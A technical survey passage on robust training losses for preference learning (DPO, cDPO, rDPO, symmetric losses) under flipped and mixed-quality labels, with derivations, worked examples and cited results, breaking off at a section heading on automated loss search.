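# Learning from noisy and mixed-quality preference data: hand-designed robust losses and losses found by automated search

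## Preference pairs, faulty labels and the two ways to a robust loss

Preference learning trains a model on comparisons. An annotator, who may be a person or another model, looks at two outputs for the same input and labels the better one, and training makes outputs like it more probable. Researchers first used this method on simulated robots and video games, and developers now use it widely to fine-tune language models, which means further training a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, but many are wrong. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that report preference noise of 20 to 40%, with both human and machine annotators. This noise is why researchers are interested in robust losses. A loss is the number that training reduces, and a robust loss still produces a good model when a substantial share of the labels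 is wrong.

Each data point is a preference pair, which consists of two outputs for the same prompt or starting state, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. A language model's outputs are answers to a request, and a simulated robot's are trajectories, which are records of how the robot moved from its starting position.

### From a comparison to a loss

Turning labels into a loss takes an assumption about where the labels come from. Most work on the subject uses the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Each output has a hidden quality score r, its reward, and the chance that an annotator prefers output 1 to output 2 depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

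P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Two outputs with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. The better output has a 73% chance if the rewards differ by 1, and 95% if they differ by 3. Under this model, some labels will therefore favour the worse output, 27% of them at a difference of 1. These labels are useful because their frequency shows how close the two outputs are in reward. The model does not account for any further labelling errors.

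The older way to use such labels, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two stages. Developers fit a separate reward model to the labels, then train the language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model (usually the language model as it stood before this training). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. The model that does best under the penalised objective has a known form: take the reference model's probability of an output, multiply it by e^(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Solving that expression for r gives β times the log of the ratio between the trained and the reference probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, so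 the prompt term cancels. What remains is the margin,

z = β [log π(chosen) − log π_ref(chosen)] − β [log π(rejected) − log π_ref(rejected)],

where π is the model in training and π_ref the reference model. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, minimises −log σ(z), averaged over the pairs.

Take one pair, with β at 0.1. The reference model gives the chosen output a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −48. Training starts from the reference model, so z starts at 0. Some steps later the two log-probabilities are −40 and −58. The chosen output has gained 10, the rejected one has lost 10, and z = 0.1 × (10 + 10) = 2. (The plain difference between the two log-probabilities, −2 at the start and 18 now, is the likelihood gap. Several other losses use it in place of the margin and need no reference model.)

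The gradient of the loss determines both the direction and the size of each update. The direction raises the log-probability of the chosen output and lowers that of the rejected one. The gradient weight, σ(−z), sets how strongly the pair moves the model. Flipping the label changes only the sign of z in the loss, so a wrong label reverses the direction and changes the weight to σ(z).

| Margin under the correct label | Loss, correct label | Gradient weight, correct label | Loss, flipped label | Gradient weight, flipped label |
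|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 4.02 | 0.98 |

At the start of DPO training, a flipped pair produces as large a gradient as a correct one. As the model learns the true order and the margin z grows, the flipped version of a pair produces a gradient e^z times as large as the correct version would. The ratio is 7.4 at a margin of 2 and about 55 at a margin of 4.

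On clean data this weighting helps because it concentrates training on pairs that the model still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues report that a simpler version without the weighting could make a language model degenerate. On noisy data, however, a pair with a negative margin may have a flipped label or a correct label that the model has yet to learn, and the margin alone is not enough to tell which.

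The damage from flipped labels depends on how the flips are distributed. Suppose every pair is equally hard and one label in ten is flipped at random. At a true margin of 2, nine correct pairs push the margin up with a total weight of 1.07, and the flipped pair pushes it down with a weight of 0.88. The two sides balance when e^z = 9, at a margin z of about 2.2. With 30% flips, they balance at 0.85. Random flips therefore leave the average push in the right direction but make it stop sooner. A large network can do worse than this average suggests because it can memorise individual pairs. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, point to evidence that networks learn general patterns early in training and fit the noisy examples later, and they schedule their method around that order.

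In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) proved that as the model contradicts a flipped label with ever greater confidence, the label's influence on the trained model does not fade to zero under DPO. The same is true of conservative DPO (cDPO) and robust DPO (rDPO), two well-known hand-designed variants for noisy labels. Their loss multiplies the gradient weight by a power of σ(z), so the weight falls again when z is very negative. With the power set to 1, a flipped pair at z = −4 has a weight of 0.018, compared with 0.98 under DPO. The drawback is that a correctly labelled pair also loses its weight when the model gets it badly wrong.

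### The ways preference data can be faulty

*RE-PO* lists annotator error, inconsistent instructions, uneven expertise and adversarial or low-effort feedback among the causes of bad labels. These causes produce different patterns of error in a dataset. A noise model is an assumption about which labels are wrong and how often, and most of the disagreement about robust losses comes from assuming different noise models.

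In the simplest case, **uniform random flips**, every pair has the same probability ε, the flip rate, of having its two labels swapped. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) use this model in *Provably Robust DPO*, with ε below one half. They assume ε is known in their theory and tune it by cross-validation in practice. Experimenters like uniform flips because they take only a few lines of code and the experimenter knows exactly which labels are wrong. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) uses only these flips to build its noisy training sets.

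**Flips on close pairs** are more realistic, since people make more mistakes when two outputs are similar in quality. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, produced them by dividing the reward difference by a temperature before applying the Bradley-Terry formula. At a temperature of 1, the label is wrong 38% of the time for a reward difference of 0.5 and 2% of the time for a difference of 4, and higher temperatures raise both figures. These flips are also the hardest to detect. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, studied how well a flipped label can be told from a correct one using a single annotation, given the true margin d and even odds beforehand. The best possible test errs with probability 1 / (1 + e^|d|), which is 38% at a margin of 0.5 and 5%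 at a margin of 3. This limit holds whatever loss is used, and only more annotations of the same pair would lower it.

Gao and colleagues compared uniform flips, close-pair flips and a third type of noise, in which Gaussian error is added to the reward of each output before the comparison. At equal noise rates the three types did similar harm, and they concluded that the rate matters but the type does not. That conclusion is probably too broad. They used a 770-million-parameter model on summarisation and dialogue, and in all three noise types the errors are unrelated to any feature of the text except its reward, so the experiments did not test errors that follow a visible feature.

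**Flips that depend on the content** are more common on some pairs than on others, for reasons such as length or difficulty. An annotator given two long answers may skim both. Xu and colleagues call it ungrounded to assume that the chance of an error is independent of the annotated text. They estimate a separate flip probability for each pair from the outputs' length, their perplexity (a measure of how improbable the text is under the model) and the trained model's implied rewards. Swapping the two outputs does not change these features, so a pair of long answers can have a high flip probability without favouring the longer or the shorter one.

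**Systematic bias** is labelling error that consistently favours one kind of answer. If annotators favour the shorter answer whatever its merits, more data of the same kind reinforces the error. Luo and colleagues compared random and systematic flips in a simulated linear model, where they could measure the angle between the learned and the true direction of preference. Averaged over flip rates from 10 to 40%, DPO's angle error was 0.38 under random flips and 0.59 when the flips followed a feature unrelated to the true preference, compared with 0.15 with corrected labels. rDPO, which corrects for the overall flip rate, reduced the total estimation error in both cases by correcting the strength of the learned preference, but it left the angle errors unchanged.

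**Mixed quality** is a problem even when every label is correct. Suppose a user asks for the boiling point of water at sea level, in degrees Celsius, and the two outputs are "about 90" and "about 20". An annotator who prefers "about 90" has labelled the pair correctly, but training on the pair still raises the probability of a wrong answer. The flip rate is zero, so a method for detecting flipped labels would find nothing to correct.

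The Bradley-Terry model can't represent this problem because it uses only the difference between two scores. On a scale from 0 to 9, it gives a pair scored 9 and 7 the same chance of a correct label as a pair scored 3 and 1, but the two pairs differ as training data. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model score outputs on that scale, built training sets of 30,000 pairs from the scores and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on them with plain DPO. Pairs with high absolute scores and a moderate gap of two or three points worked best. Fujisawa and colleagues distinguish noise in the outputs from noise in the labels, but they set output noise aside because of an earlier proof that DPO withstands it. The experiments in *AIR* make it hard to ignore output noise in practice.

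Two papers explain why a poor chosen output does so much harm. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that probabilities add up to one, so raising the probability of a poor output takes probability from others, including good ones. It argues that lowering the probability of a good output by mistake matters less, since many other good outputs remain. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) considers the special case where β is 1 and the rejected outputs come from the reference model. The ideal result of DPO then reproduces the distribution of the chosen outputs, so their quality limits the quality of the trained model. The quality of the rejected output matters less, but its effect isn't negligible. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) points out that a very poor rejected output makes the comparison too easy. The margin grows quickly, the gradient weight shrinks as in the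 table above, and the pair stops contributing to training.

### Two routes to a robust loss

One way to get a robust loss is to start with a noise model and derive the loss from it by hand. cDPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, treats each label as correct only with probability 1 − ε. rDPO, from Chowdhury and colleagues, corrects the loss so that its average over random flips equals the loss on clean labels. This approach makes the assumption about noise explicit and allows proofs, but the proofs apply only where the noise model holds. Luo and colleagues object that a single flip rate treats every pair alike and so cannot identify the mislabelled ones. Xu and colleagues use a separate rate for each pair, and their guarantee then depends on estimating those rates accurately. The theory also extends beyond DPO. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*,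 Im and Li analyse mislabelling and annotator uncertainty for a broad family of losses on preference pairs.

The other route is objective discovery, an automated search for a training loss. In *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024) built preference data for a simulated four-legged robot and deliberately corrupted it, in one version by flipping labels at random and in another by mixing trajectories from a good and a poor agent. In the mixed version, about a quarter of the pairs compare two trajectories from the poor agent. They then trained agents with many candidate losses, measured the reward each agent earned, and adjusted the loss accordingly, without having to specify a noise model. The resulting losses can look quite unlike DPO. The hand-designed losses plotted in the paper make their largest updates on pairs where the agent disagrees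 with the label. A loss found on data with 30% flips makes small updates on those pairs and larger ones as the agent's agreement with the label grows.

A searched loss still depends on a noise model, which is set by the corrupted data used in the search. A search on data with 30% of labels flipped at random selects whatever works on that noise, for that robot and that amount of data, and some of what it selects may be useless elsewhere. When Alfano and colleagues applied their most flexible searched losses to language models, the results were poor, which they attributed to overfitting to the robot task. Four tests can help show whether searched losses are robust in general or fitted to one artificial corruption. Hand-designed losses should be tested in the same way, since a formula derived from uniform flips can also fail when the flips are not uniform.

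*Other flip rates.* A loss found at one flip rate should also work well at higher and lower rates without a new search or retuning. The rates tested should include zero, because protection against noise can reduce accuracy when the labels are clean. In simulations by Luo and colleagues, rDPO had a relative error of 0.445 on clean labels, compared with 0.162 for DPO.

Success under random flips predicts little about performance under biased ones. *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) compared its own method with Dr. DPO, a hand-designed loss that guards against worst-case noise. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with 20% random flips, Dr. DPO nearly matched that method, with a length-controlled win rate of 27.4% against 27.8%. In a second experiment, on the smaller Pythia-2.8B, labels were flipped according to length to create a bias towards short answers, and Dr. DPO did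 worse than ordinary DPO at flip rates of 20% and above. The paper was promoting a competing method, and the two experiments used different models, but the result is still a clear warning that a robust loss can do worse than no protection at all. The corresponding test for a searched loss is to find it on flipped labels and try it on mixed-quality data, or the reverse.

*Other tasks.* The same formula should work for another robot, and for a language model, with no further search. Moving from robots to language models is a large step. Alfano and colleagues note that their robot data covers the possible states and actions fairly well, while preference data for language models covers only a small fraction of what a model could write. A loss that keeps making large updates on pairs the model already ranks correctly may be harmless for a robot but destructive for a language model.

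With real annotation errors, nobody has a list of the wrong labels, so the only evidence is the quality of the trained model, which someone also has to judge. The rate of injected flips may not even match the total amount of noise, since experimenters usually add flips to labels that already contain errors. If a quarter of the labels are already wrong, flipping 20% of all labels at random raises the share of wrong labels to 35% (less than 45%, because some flips correct errors). A loss tuned to the injected 20% would then assume the wrong rate, and the original errors may not follow any pattern that random flips can reproduce.

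## What the mathematics guarantees for hand-designed losses

cDPO and rDPO both assume uniform random flips at a rate ε. Both methods amount to adding one term to the DPO loss, a multiple of the margin z. The two terms have opposite signs, which looks odd for two answers to one problem. cDPO weakens the push that a pair gives the model, and rDPO strengthens it. They differ because they guard against different kinds of damage. cDPO limits how far the model can go in fitting any single label, while rDPO undoes the shrinkage that flips cause on average over many labels.

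### Deriving cDPO and rDPO

Write L(z) = −log σ(z) for the DPO loss on a pair with margin z. With the label flipped, the same pair has the loss L(−z). Since σ(z) / σ(−z) = e^z, taking logs gives

L(−z) = L(z) + z,

so a flip adds exactly z to the loss.

For cDPO, start from σ(z), the probability that the model implicitly gives to an annotator preferring the chosen output. If labels flip with probability ε, the model's probability for the label in the dataset becomes (1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z): either the annotator preferred that output and the label survived, or the annotator preferred the other one and the label flipped. The negative log of this sum is the ordinary maximum-likelihood loss for noisy labels. Chowdhury and colleagues then apply Jensen's inequality, by which the log of an average is at least the average of the logs. It puts the likelihood loss at or below

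(1 − ε)L(z) + εL(−z),

and this upper bound is the conservative loss from Eric Mitchell's 2023 note, *A note on DPO with noisy preferences and relationship to IPO*. Label smoothing leads to the same formula, since it replaces a target of 100% for the chosen output with a target of 1 − ε. Substituting L(z) + z for L(−z) gives

cDPO: L(z) + εz.

Replacing the likelihood loss with its upper bound, the cDPO loss, makes training more sensitive to wrong labels. At ε = 0.2 the likelihood loss can never exceed −log 0.2, or 1.61, because it includes a 20% chance that the label was flipped, even when the model is certain of the opposite order. A label that strongly contradicts the model therefore loses its influence. At z = −4 its gradient weight is 0.05, compared with 0.78 under cDPO.

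For rDPO, call the unknown loss R(z). Its average over random flips must equal the DPO loss on the correct label, whichever of the two outputs is the better one:

(1 − ε)R(z) + εR(−z) = L(z)
(1 − ε)R(−z) + εR(z) = L(−z)

Multiply the upper equation by 1 − ε and the lower one by ε, then subtract. The terms in R(−z) cancel, and R(z) is left with the coefficient (1 − ε)² − ε², which simplifies to 1 − 2ε. So

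R(z) = [(1 − ε)L(z) − εL(−z)] / (1 − 2ε).

Chowdhury and colleagues reach this formula by another path, looking for preference scores whose log-odds stay the same with and without noise. To check that it is unbiased, put it back into the average over flips:

(1 − ε)R(z) + εR(−z) = [(1 − ε)²L(z) − ε(1 − ε)L(−z) + ε(1 − ε)L(−z) − ε²L(z)] / (1 − 2ε) = L(z).

The two middle terms cancel and the rest is (1 − 2ε)L(z) / (1 − 2ε). Since the pair of equations has only one solution, no other function of the margin is an unbiased version of DPO. Replacing L(−z) with L(z) + z once more gives

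rDPO: L(z) − εz / (1 − 2ε).

At ε = 0.2, cDPO adds 0.2z to the DPO loss, while rDPO subtracts 0.33z. In TRL, a software library for this kind of training, users set the assumed flip rate for both methods with the argument label_smoothing, which Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes as the probability that labels are noisy. Raising this value weakens the push toward larger z under cDPO but strengthens it under rDPO.

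### The push from a single pair

The gradient weight is the slope of the loss with its sign reversed. It is σ(−z) for DPO, σ(−z) − ε for cDPO and σ(−z) + ε / (1 − 2ε) for rDPO, so the corrections shift the weight by a constant that does not depend on the pair. With ε at 0.2:

| Margin under the label in the dataset | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.681 | 1.214 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.833 |
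| 1.39 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.533 |
| 2 | 0.119 | −0.081 | 0.452 |
| 4 | 0.018 | −0.182 | 0.351 |

cDPO stops pushing where σ(−z) = ε, which happens at z = ln((1 − ε)/ε). For ε = 0.2 that is ln 4, about 1.39. Past this point the weight is negative, and training pulls the margin back down. The stopping point falls as the assumed noise rises, from 2.20 at ε = 0.1 to 0.41 at ε = 0.4. IPO, the other method in the title of Mitchell's note, also aims at a finite margin: it minimises the squared distance between the margin and a fixed target, which is 1/2 in the notation of Chowdhury and colleagues.

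rDPO never stops. Its weight shrinks as the margin grows but stays above ε / (1 − 2ε), which is 0.33 at ε = 0.2 and 2 at ε = 0.4. It also pushes hardest on the labels that the model contradicts, and those are the likeliest to be wrong. Giving a flipped pair a weight of 1.214 seems a strange way to protect a model from flipped pairs.

If pairs have a true margin of 2 and one label in five is flipped, a correct label has z = 2, while a flipped one has z = −2 and pushes the opposite way. Under rDPO the average push towards the true order is 0.8 × 0.452 − 0.2 × 1.214 = 0.119, the same as DPO gives on clean labels. Under DPO on these noisy labels it is 0.8 × 0.119 − 0.2 × 0.881 = −0.081, so the margin shrinks. Under cDPO it is −0.201, so the margin shrinks faster.

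The figure of −0.081 also appears in the table, as the cDPO weight at z = 2. The two values match because averaging the DPO loss over random flips gives (1 − ε)L(z) + εL(−z), which is the cDPO formula. Training with DPO on uniformly flipped labels is therefore already cDPO on average, and a developer who then selects cDPO applies the same smoothing a second time.

### Many labels per pair, or one

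One output's lead over another is its share of the labels minus the other's share. If 90% of careful annotators would prefer output A to output B, A's lead is 80 points. Flipping labels at rate ε multiplies the lead by 1 − 2ε, so at ε = 0.2 it drops to 48 points, or 74% against 26%. With enough labels for this pair, DPO settles at the margin that matches the lead in the data. cDPO settles at the margin that matches this lead multiplied again by 1 − 2ε, and rDPO at the margin that matches it divided by 1 − 2ε.

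| Training | Lead that the model learns | Final margin |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 80 points | 2.20 |
| DPO, 20% flips | 48 points | 1.05 |
| cDPO, 20% flips | 29 points | 0.59 |
| rDPO, 20% flips | 80 points | 2.20 |

rDPO alone recovers the strength of the preference. Yet all three methods put A above B, because multiplying or dividing a lead by a positive number cannot reverse it. This fits the simulation by Luo and colleagues, where rDPO corrected only the strength of the learned preference.

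Most preference datasets contain one label for each pair, which gives the favoured output a lead of 100 points. If a model is flexible enough to set the margin of each training pair separately, the DPO loss on such a pair reaches its minimum only at an infinite margin, though progress slows as the gradient weight fades. With ε = 0.2, cDPO reduces the lead to 60 points, and its loss is lowest at a margin of 1.39. rDPO divides the lead by 0.6, which raises it to 167 points, more than any probability can match. Its loss at margin z is L(z) − 0.33z. As z grows, L(z) tends to zero while −0.33z keeps falling, so the loss has no lower bound. The same happens with several labels per pair whenever more than a share 1 − ε of them agree, as when nine annotators out of ten agree and ε is 0.2.

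Unbiasedness does not prevent this, because it guarantees only that the loss is right on average over the flips for a model chosen before they are drawn. In training, the flips are already in the data and the optimiser fits the model to them. A sufficiently flexible model can lower its rDPO loss indefinitely by growing more confident of every label in the training set, including the flipped ones, and a low training loss is then no sign of a good model. In practice, something other than the loss has to limit this, such as a small learning rate, a single pass over the data, or parameter sharing between pairs, which makes a wrong label in one pair conflict with correct labels in similar ones.

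Even when the rDPO loss is correct on average, its value on a single pair can be far from that average. At a true margin of z = 2 and ε = 0.4, the loss is −3.87 on a correct label and 6.13 on a flipped one. Only over many such pairs does the average approach 0.13, the DPO loss on clean labels. The variance of the loss on a pair is ε(1 − ε)z² / (1 − 2ε)², which grows without limit as ε approaches one half.

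cDPO has the opposite merits. A model that memorises a flipped label under cDPO ends at a margin of −1.39 on that pair instead of running off towards minus infinity, which limits the harm. A correct label can't take it beyond +1.39 either. Where the main danger is memorisation, cDPO is the more sensible loss of the two, and where the model is too small to memorise and the data plentiful, rDPO is. The noise model is identical in both situations, so it can't settle the choice.

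### The error bound for rDPO

Chowdhury and colleagues went beyond unbiasedness and bounded how far a model trained with rDPO falls short of the best possible one. Let n be the number of pairs and d the number of trainable parameters. When the data covers the features well, the shortfall in expected reward is, with high probability, at most a constant times

√κ / (γβ(1 − 2ε)) × √(d / n).

The guarantee requires that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that labels are flipped uniformly at a known rate below one half. The trained model must be log-linear, meaning that the log-probability of an output is, apart from the normalising constant, a weighted sum of fixed features, and training changes only the weights. For a language model, this corresponds to training only the last layer. The weights and features must also be bounded, which rules out the runaway margins just described.

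The starting model must also have good coverage. The preference pairs come from its outputs, so if those outputs don't vary in every direction of the feature space, the data contain no information about some of the weights. κ measures how much a trained model's outputs could vary, relative to how much the starting model's outputs vary in the direction they cover least. If the sample doesn't cover every direction, the bound gains a term that shrinks only as one over the fourth root of n.

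The remaining symbol, γ, is the slope of the logistic curve at the largest margin the model can produce. It is 0.25 if margins stay near zero, 0.018 if they can reach 4 and 0.0003 if they can reach 8. The number of pairs the bound requires grows with 1/γ², so at realistic margins it is enormous and useless as a forecast. Chowdhury and colleagues also state a version for full neural networks, but it is weaker still. It contains a term that comes from the network's curvature and does not shrink as data accumulates, so it does not guarantee that more pairs bring the model to the optimum.

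Solving the bound for n shows that, at a flip rate of ε, rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many noisy pairs as DPO needs clean pairs for the same guarantee. The factor is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20%, 6.25 at 30% and 25 at 40%. *ROPO* cites noise rates of 20 to 40%, which would therefore require about 3 to 25 times as many pairs. By this measure, 60,000 noisy pairs are equivalent to 9,600 clean pairs at a flip rate of 30% and to 2,400 at 40%.

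Strictly, this compares two upper bounds, and an upper bound shows how much data is enough, not how much is necessary. There is still good reason to take the factor seriously. Suppose careful annotators split 60 to 40 on a pair, a lead of 20 points. Flipping 30% of the labels cuts the lead to 8 points. The number of labels needed to tell a small lead from a tie grows with the inverse square of the lead, so the flips multiply it by (20/8)², or 6.25. The flips destroy information, so a cleverer formula would not avoid the need for extra labels as long as the wrong labels look like the right ones. rDPO ensures that the model learns the right thing on average from the information that remains.

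### Symmetric losses

rDPO needs to know ε. Another family of losses does not. Call a loss ℓ symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = K for every z, where K is a constant. Its average over uniform flips is

(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + ε[K − ℓ(z)] = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK.

The flips shrink the loss by a fixed factor and add a constant, so they don't change which model has the lowest loss for any ε below one half. Accuracy behaves the same way. A model that ranks 80% of pairs correctly scores 68% against labels with 20% flips, but a better model still scores higher than a worse one.

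Differentiating the symmetry condition shows that a symmetric loss has the same slope at z and −z, so a pair gets the same gradient weight whether its label agrees with the model or contradicts it. Under DPO, the ratio between the two weights is e^z instead of 1. With equal weights, the correct labels determine the overall update because they outnumber the wrong ones.

Three symmetric losses are common in work on classification:

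| Loss | Formula | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | σ(−z) | σ(z)σ(−z): 0.25 at z = 0, 0.105 at ±2, 0.018 at ±4 |
| Ramp | 1/2 − z/2, cut off at 0 and 1 | 1/2 between −1 and 1, zero outside |
| Linear, or "unhinged" | 1 − z | 1 everywhere |

The sigmoid loss has the same gradient weight as the loss of Fujisawa and colleagues with its power set to 1. The linear loss is what rDPO becomes, after rescaling, when the labels are almost pure noise. Multiplying rDPO by 1 − 2ε leaves its minimiser unchanged, and as ε approaches one half, the logistic part of the rescaled loss vanishes and −z/2 remains. The total linear loss depends on the data only through how often each output was chosen minus how often it was rejected, so each flipped label cancels one correct label but does no further harm. However, the linear loss, like rDPO, has no lower bound, and it gives pairs that the model already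 ranks correctly the same gradient weight as pairs that it gets wrong.

Earlier work on classification had shown that symmetric losses are robust to uniform label flips. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to preference pairs. Its method, SymPO, applies a symmetric loss to the margin z. The paper also covers asymmetric noise, where a label is wrong with probability ε₁ if it should favour the first output in the pair and ε₂ if it should favour the second. An annotator who tends to prefer whichever output appears first would have a low ε₁ and a high ε₂.

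The reduction to symmetric noise relies on a property of preference data that ordinary classification lacks. Swapping the two outputs and reversing the label describes the same comparison and leaves the loss unchanged. Swapping each pair with probability 1/2 therefore changes no loss value, but the better output now comes first half the time, and the error rate is the same in both positions. If the better output originally came first in a share q of the pairs, and labels were wrong at rate ε₁ when it came first and ε₂ when it came second, the common rate is qε₁ + (1 − q)ε₂. In the paper's example, q = 0.8, ε₁ = 0 and ε₂ = 0.5 give a rate of 0.1. The argument for uniform flips then applies, so of any two reward functions, the one with the lower symmetric loss on noisy labels also has the lower loss on clean ones.

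The 2025 proof has a gap at this step, because an equal error rate in both positions doesn't imply an equal rate on every pair. Suppose half the pairs are about cooking, with the better output always first, and half are about law, with the better output always second. Let ε₁ be 0 and ε₂ be 0.4. After the coin tosses, the error rate is 20% in both positions, but every wrong label is still on a law pair. A symmetric loss then gives cooking pairs their full weight and law pairs only 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2 of theirs. If the model can't fit both subjects well, training will favour cooking. The reduction holds if someone shuffles the two outputs before annotators see them, since position is then unrelated to content and every pair has the same average error rate. It covers an annotator's preference for the first position, but not the example that Nishimori and colleagues give as motivation, an annotator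 who always prefers GPT-4's outputs to those of an older model, because those errors depend on which model wrote the output rather than on its position.

Nishimori and colleagues show that a reward learned with a symmetric loss puts outputs in the true order if the loss is classification-calibrated, which means that its minimiser ranks every pair as the majority does. All the common symmetric losses meet this condition. They also prove that any reward in the true order is enough to raise the expected true reward above that of the reference model, because the ideal model weights outputs by e^(r/β), so a correct order moves probability from worse outputs to better ones.

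The theorem guarantees only improvement over the reference model, so a model can satisfy it and still fall well short of the ideal. Suppose three outputs have true rewards of 0, 1 and 5, the reference model gives each a probability of one third, and β = 1. The reference model's average true reward is 2.0 and the ideal model's is 4.9. A learned reward of 0, 4 and 4.1 ranks the outputs correctly, but the resulting model divides its probability almost evenly between the mediocre output and the best one, and its average true reward is 3.1.

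Symmetric losses preserve the order of rewards but not their size, because the optimal margin does not depend on how large the majority is. On a pair where careful annotators split 51 to 49, the sigmoid loss has its minimum at an infinite margin, just as it does for a split of 99 to 1. With the ramp loss, any margin above 1 is optimal in both cases. DPO's logistic loss can recover the split, and from it the difference in reward. Choosing rDPO over a symmetric loss therefore keeps the size of the reward but requires ε.

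With unlimited data and an unrestricted model, ordinary DPO also ranks responses correctly, because the logistic loss is classification-calibrated too and uniform flips at a rate below one half don't change which response the majority prefers in any pair. The ranking theorem therefore separates symmetric losses from DPO less than it may seem to. The result specific to symmetric losses is the comparison of any two reward functions, which still applies when the model is too limited to represent the true reward.

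The differences were large on finite data. In one experiment, Nishimori and colleagues paired images of handwritten digits, used the digit as the reward, drew preference labels from the Bradley-Terry model and then flipped some of them. They trained a small network for 100 passes over 10,000 pairs and measured how often it scored the larger digit higher.

| Loss | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
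|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, as in DPO | 89.8% | 73.9% | 58.3% |
| Linear | 77.7% | 74.0% | 61.6% |
| Sigmoid | 91.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |
| Ramp | 92.2% | 86.8% | 70.8% |

The sigmoid and ramp losses were clearly better than the logistic loss under noise, and slightly better even without added flips, when some Bradley-Terry labels already favoured the smaller digit. The linear loss is also symmetric and has the same guarantee, but it was 12 percentage points less accurate than the logistic loss on unflipped labels. Its accuracy fell little when 20% of the labels were flipped, but it was already so low that this hardly counts as robustness. The models trained for a hundred passes over 10,000 pairs, which is enough to memorise many of the labels, and memorisation probably caused most of the logistic loss's drop in accuracy. The proofs rule out memorisation by assuming unlimited data. Im and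 Li instead analyse training that stops after a finite number of steps, as real training does.

The published version, *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2026), claims only "competitive or higher performance" compared with existing robust methods when noise is high.

### Unknown flip rates, biased flips and mixed quality

**An unknown ε** matters more for rDPO than for the other losses. Flips at the true rate multiply the lead by 1 − 2ε, and rDPO divides by 1 − 2e, where e is the rate the developer assumes. If the true rate is 20% and the assumed rate is 10%, a lead of 80 points becomes 60, which is still better than the 48 that DPO would learn. If the assumed rate is 30%, the lead becomes 120 points, above the maximum possible 100, and the margin grows without limit. Underestimating the noise therefore corrects only part of the shrinkage, while overestimating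 it can leave the loss with no minimum. Symmetric losses avoid the problem, and cDPO with a wrong rate stops at a different margin.

There may also be no single ε. *RE-PO* argues against treating all labels as equally reliable when annotators differ in expertise and effort. If half the annotators are wrong 5% of the time, the other half are wrong 35% of the time, and pairs are assigned at random, each label has a 20% chance of being wrong. rDPO with ε = 0.2 is then still unbiased, but it wastes information. The value of a label is roughly proportional to (1 − 2ε)², which is 0.81 for a careful annotator and 0.09 for a careless one, an average of 0.45. Treating every label as having a 20% error rate reduces this to 0.36. Knowing who labelled each pair would therefore be worth about a quarter more data, but a loss that depends only on the margin can't use that information.

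**Flips that depend on the content** do more damage, because they can reverse a lead. Suppose annotators favour short answers. The longer answer is better in a quarter of the pairs, and 65% of the labels are wrong in those pairs, compared with 5% in the rest. The overall flip rate is again 20%, so a developer who measured it correctly would set ε to 0.2. Now consider a pair from that quarter for which careful annotators would all prefer the longer answer. The biased labels give that answer a lead of −30 points, so DPO learns the wrong order, with a margin of −0.62. rDPO divides the lead by 0.6, which gives −50 points and a margin of −1.10, a larger error than DPO's. cDPO has the smallest error of the three, with a margin of −0.36. A symmetric loss follows the majority of the labels, so it also learns the wrong order.

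rDPO amplifies whatever lead the data contains, on the assumption that noise has weakened a true one. When the lead is itself the error, the correction makes it worse. The milder case, in which close pairs have more errors but never more than half, leaves the order intact and distorts only the strengths. Nishimori and colleagues name this dependence on the pair as a limit of their theory, and give close pairs as the example.

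When the data is of mixed quality but the labels are correct, ε should be zero. Both cDPO and rDPO then reduce to DPO, so they offer no protection against poor chosen outputs. A developer who mistakes mixed quality for label noise and sets ε to 0.25 adds 0.5 to the rDPO weight of every pair, which pushes the model harder towards the chosen outputs, including the poor ones.

In theory, comparisons between poor outputs do no harm. Under a log-linear model with good coverage, a correct preference for the better of two bad answers is evidence about the same weights that determine the reward of good answers. The symmetric-loss theorem makes the stronger assumption that every possible pair of outputs, including a good one and a poor one, has some chance of appearing in the data. Real preference data for language models is far from meeting this assumption. If a dataset compares good outputs only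 with good ones and poor outputs only with poor ones, the order between a good output and a poor one is undetermined even if every label is correct.

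## How a loss is searched for

An automated search replaces the proofs behind cDPO, rDPO and the symmetric losses with trial and error. The losses it can find depend on which candidates it can try and how it scores them. Alfano and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) drew their candidates from a family of losses called mirror preference optimisation (MPO), which they obtained by relaxing two assumptions in the derivation of DPO.

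### From DPO to a family of losses

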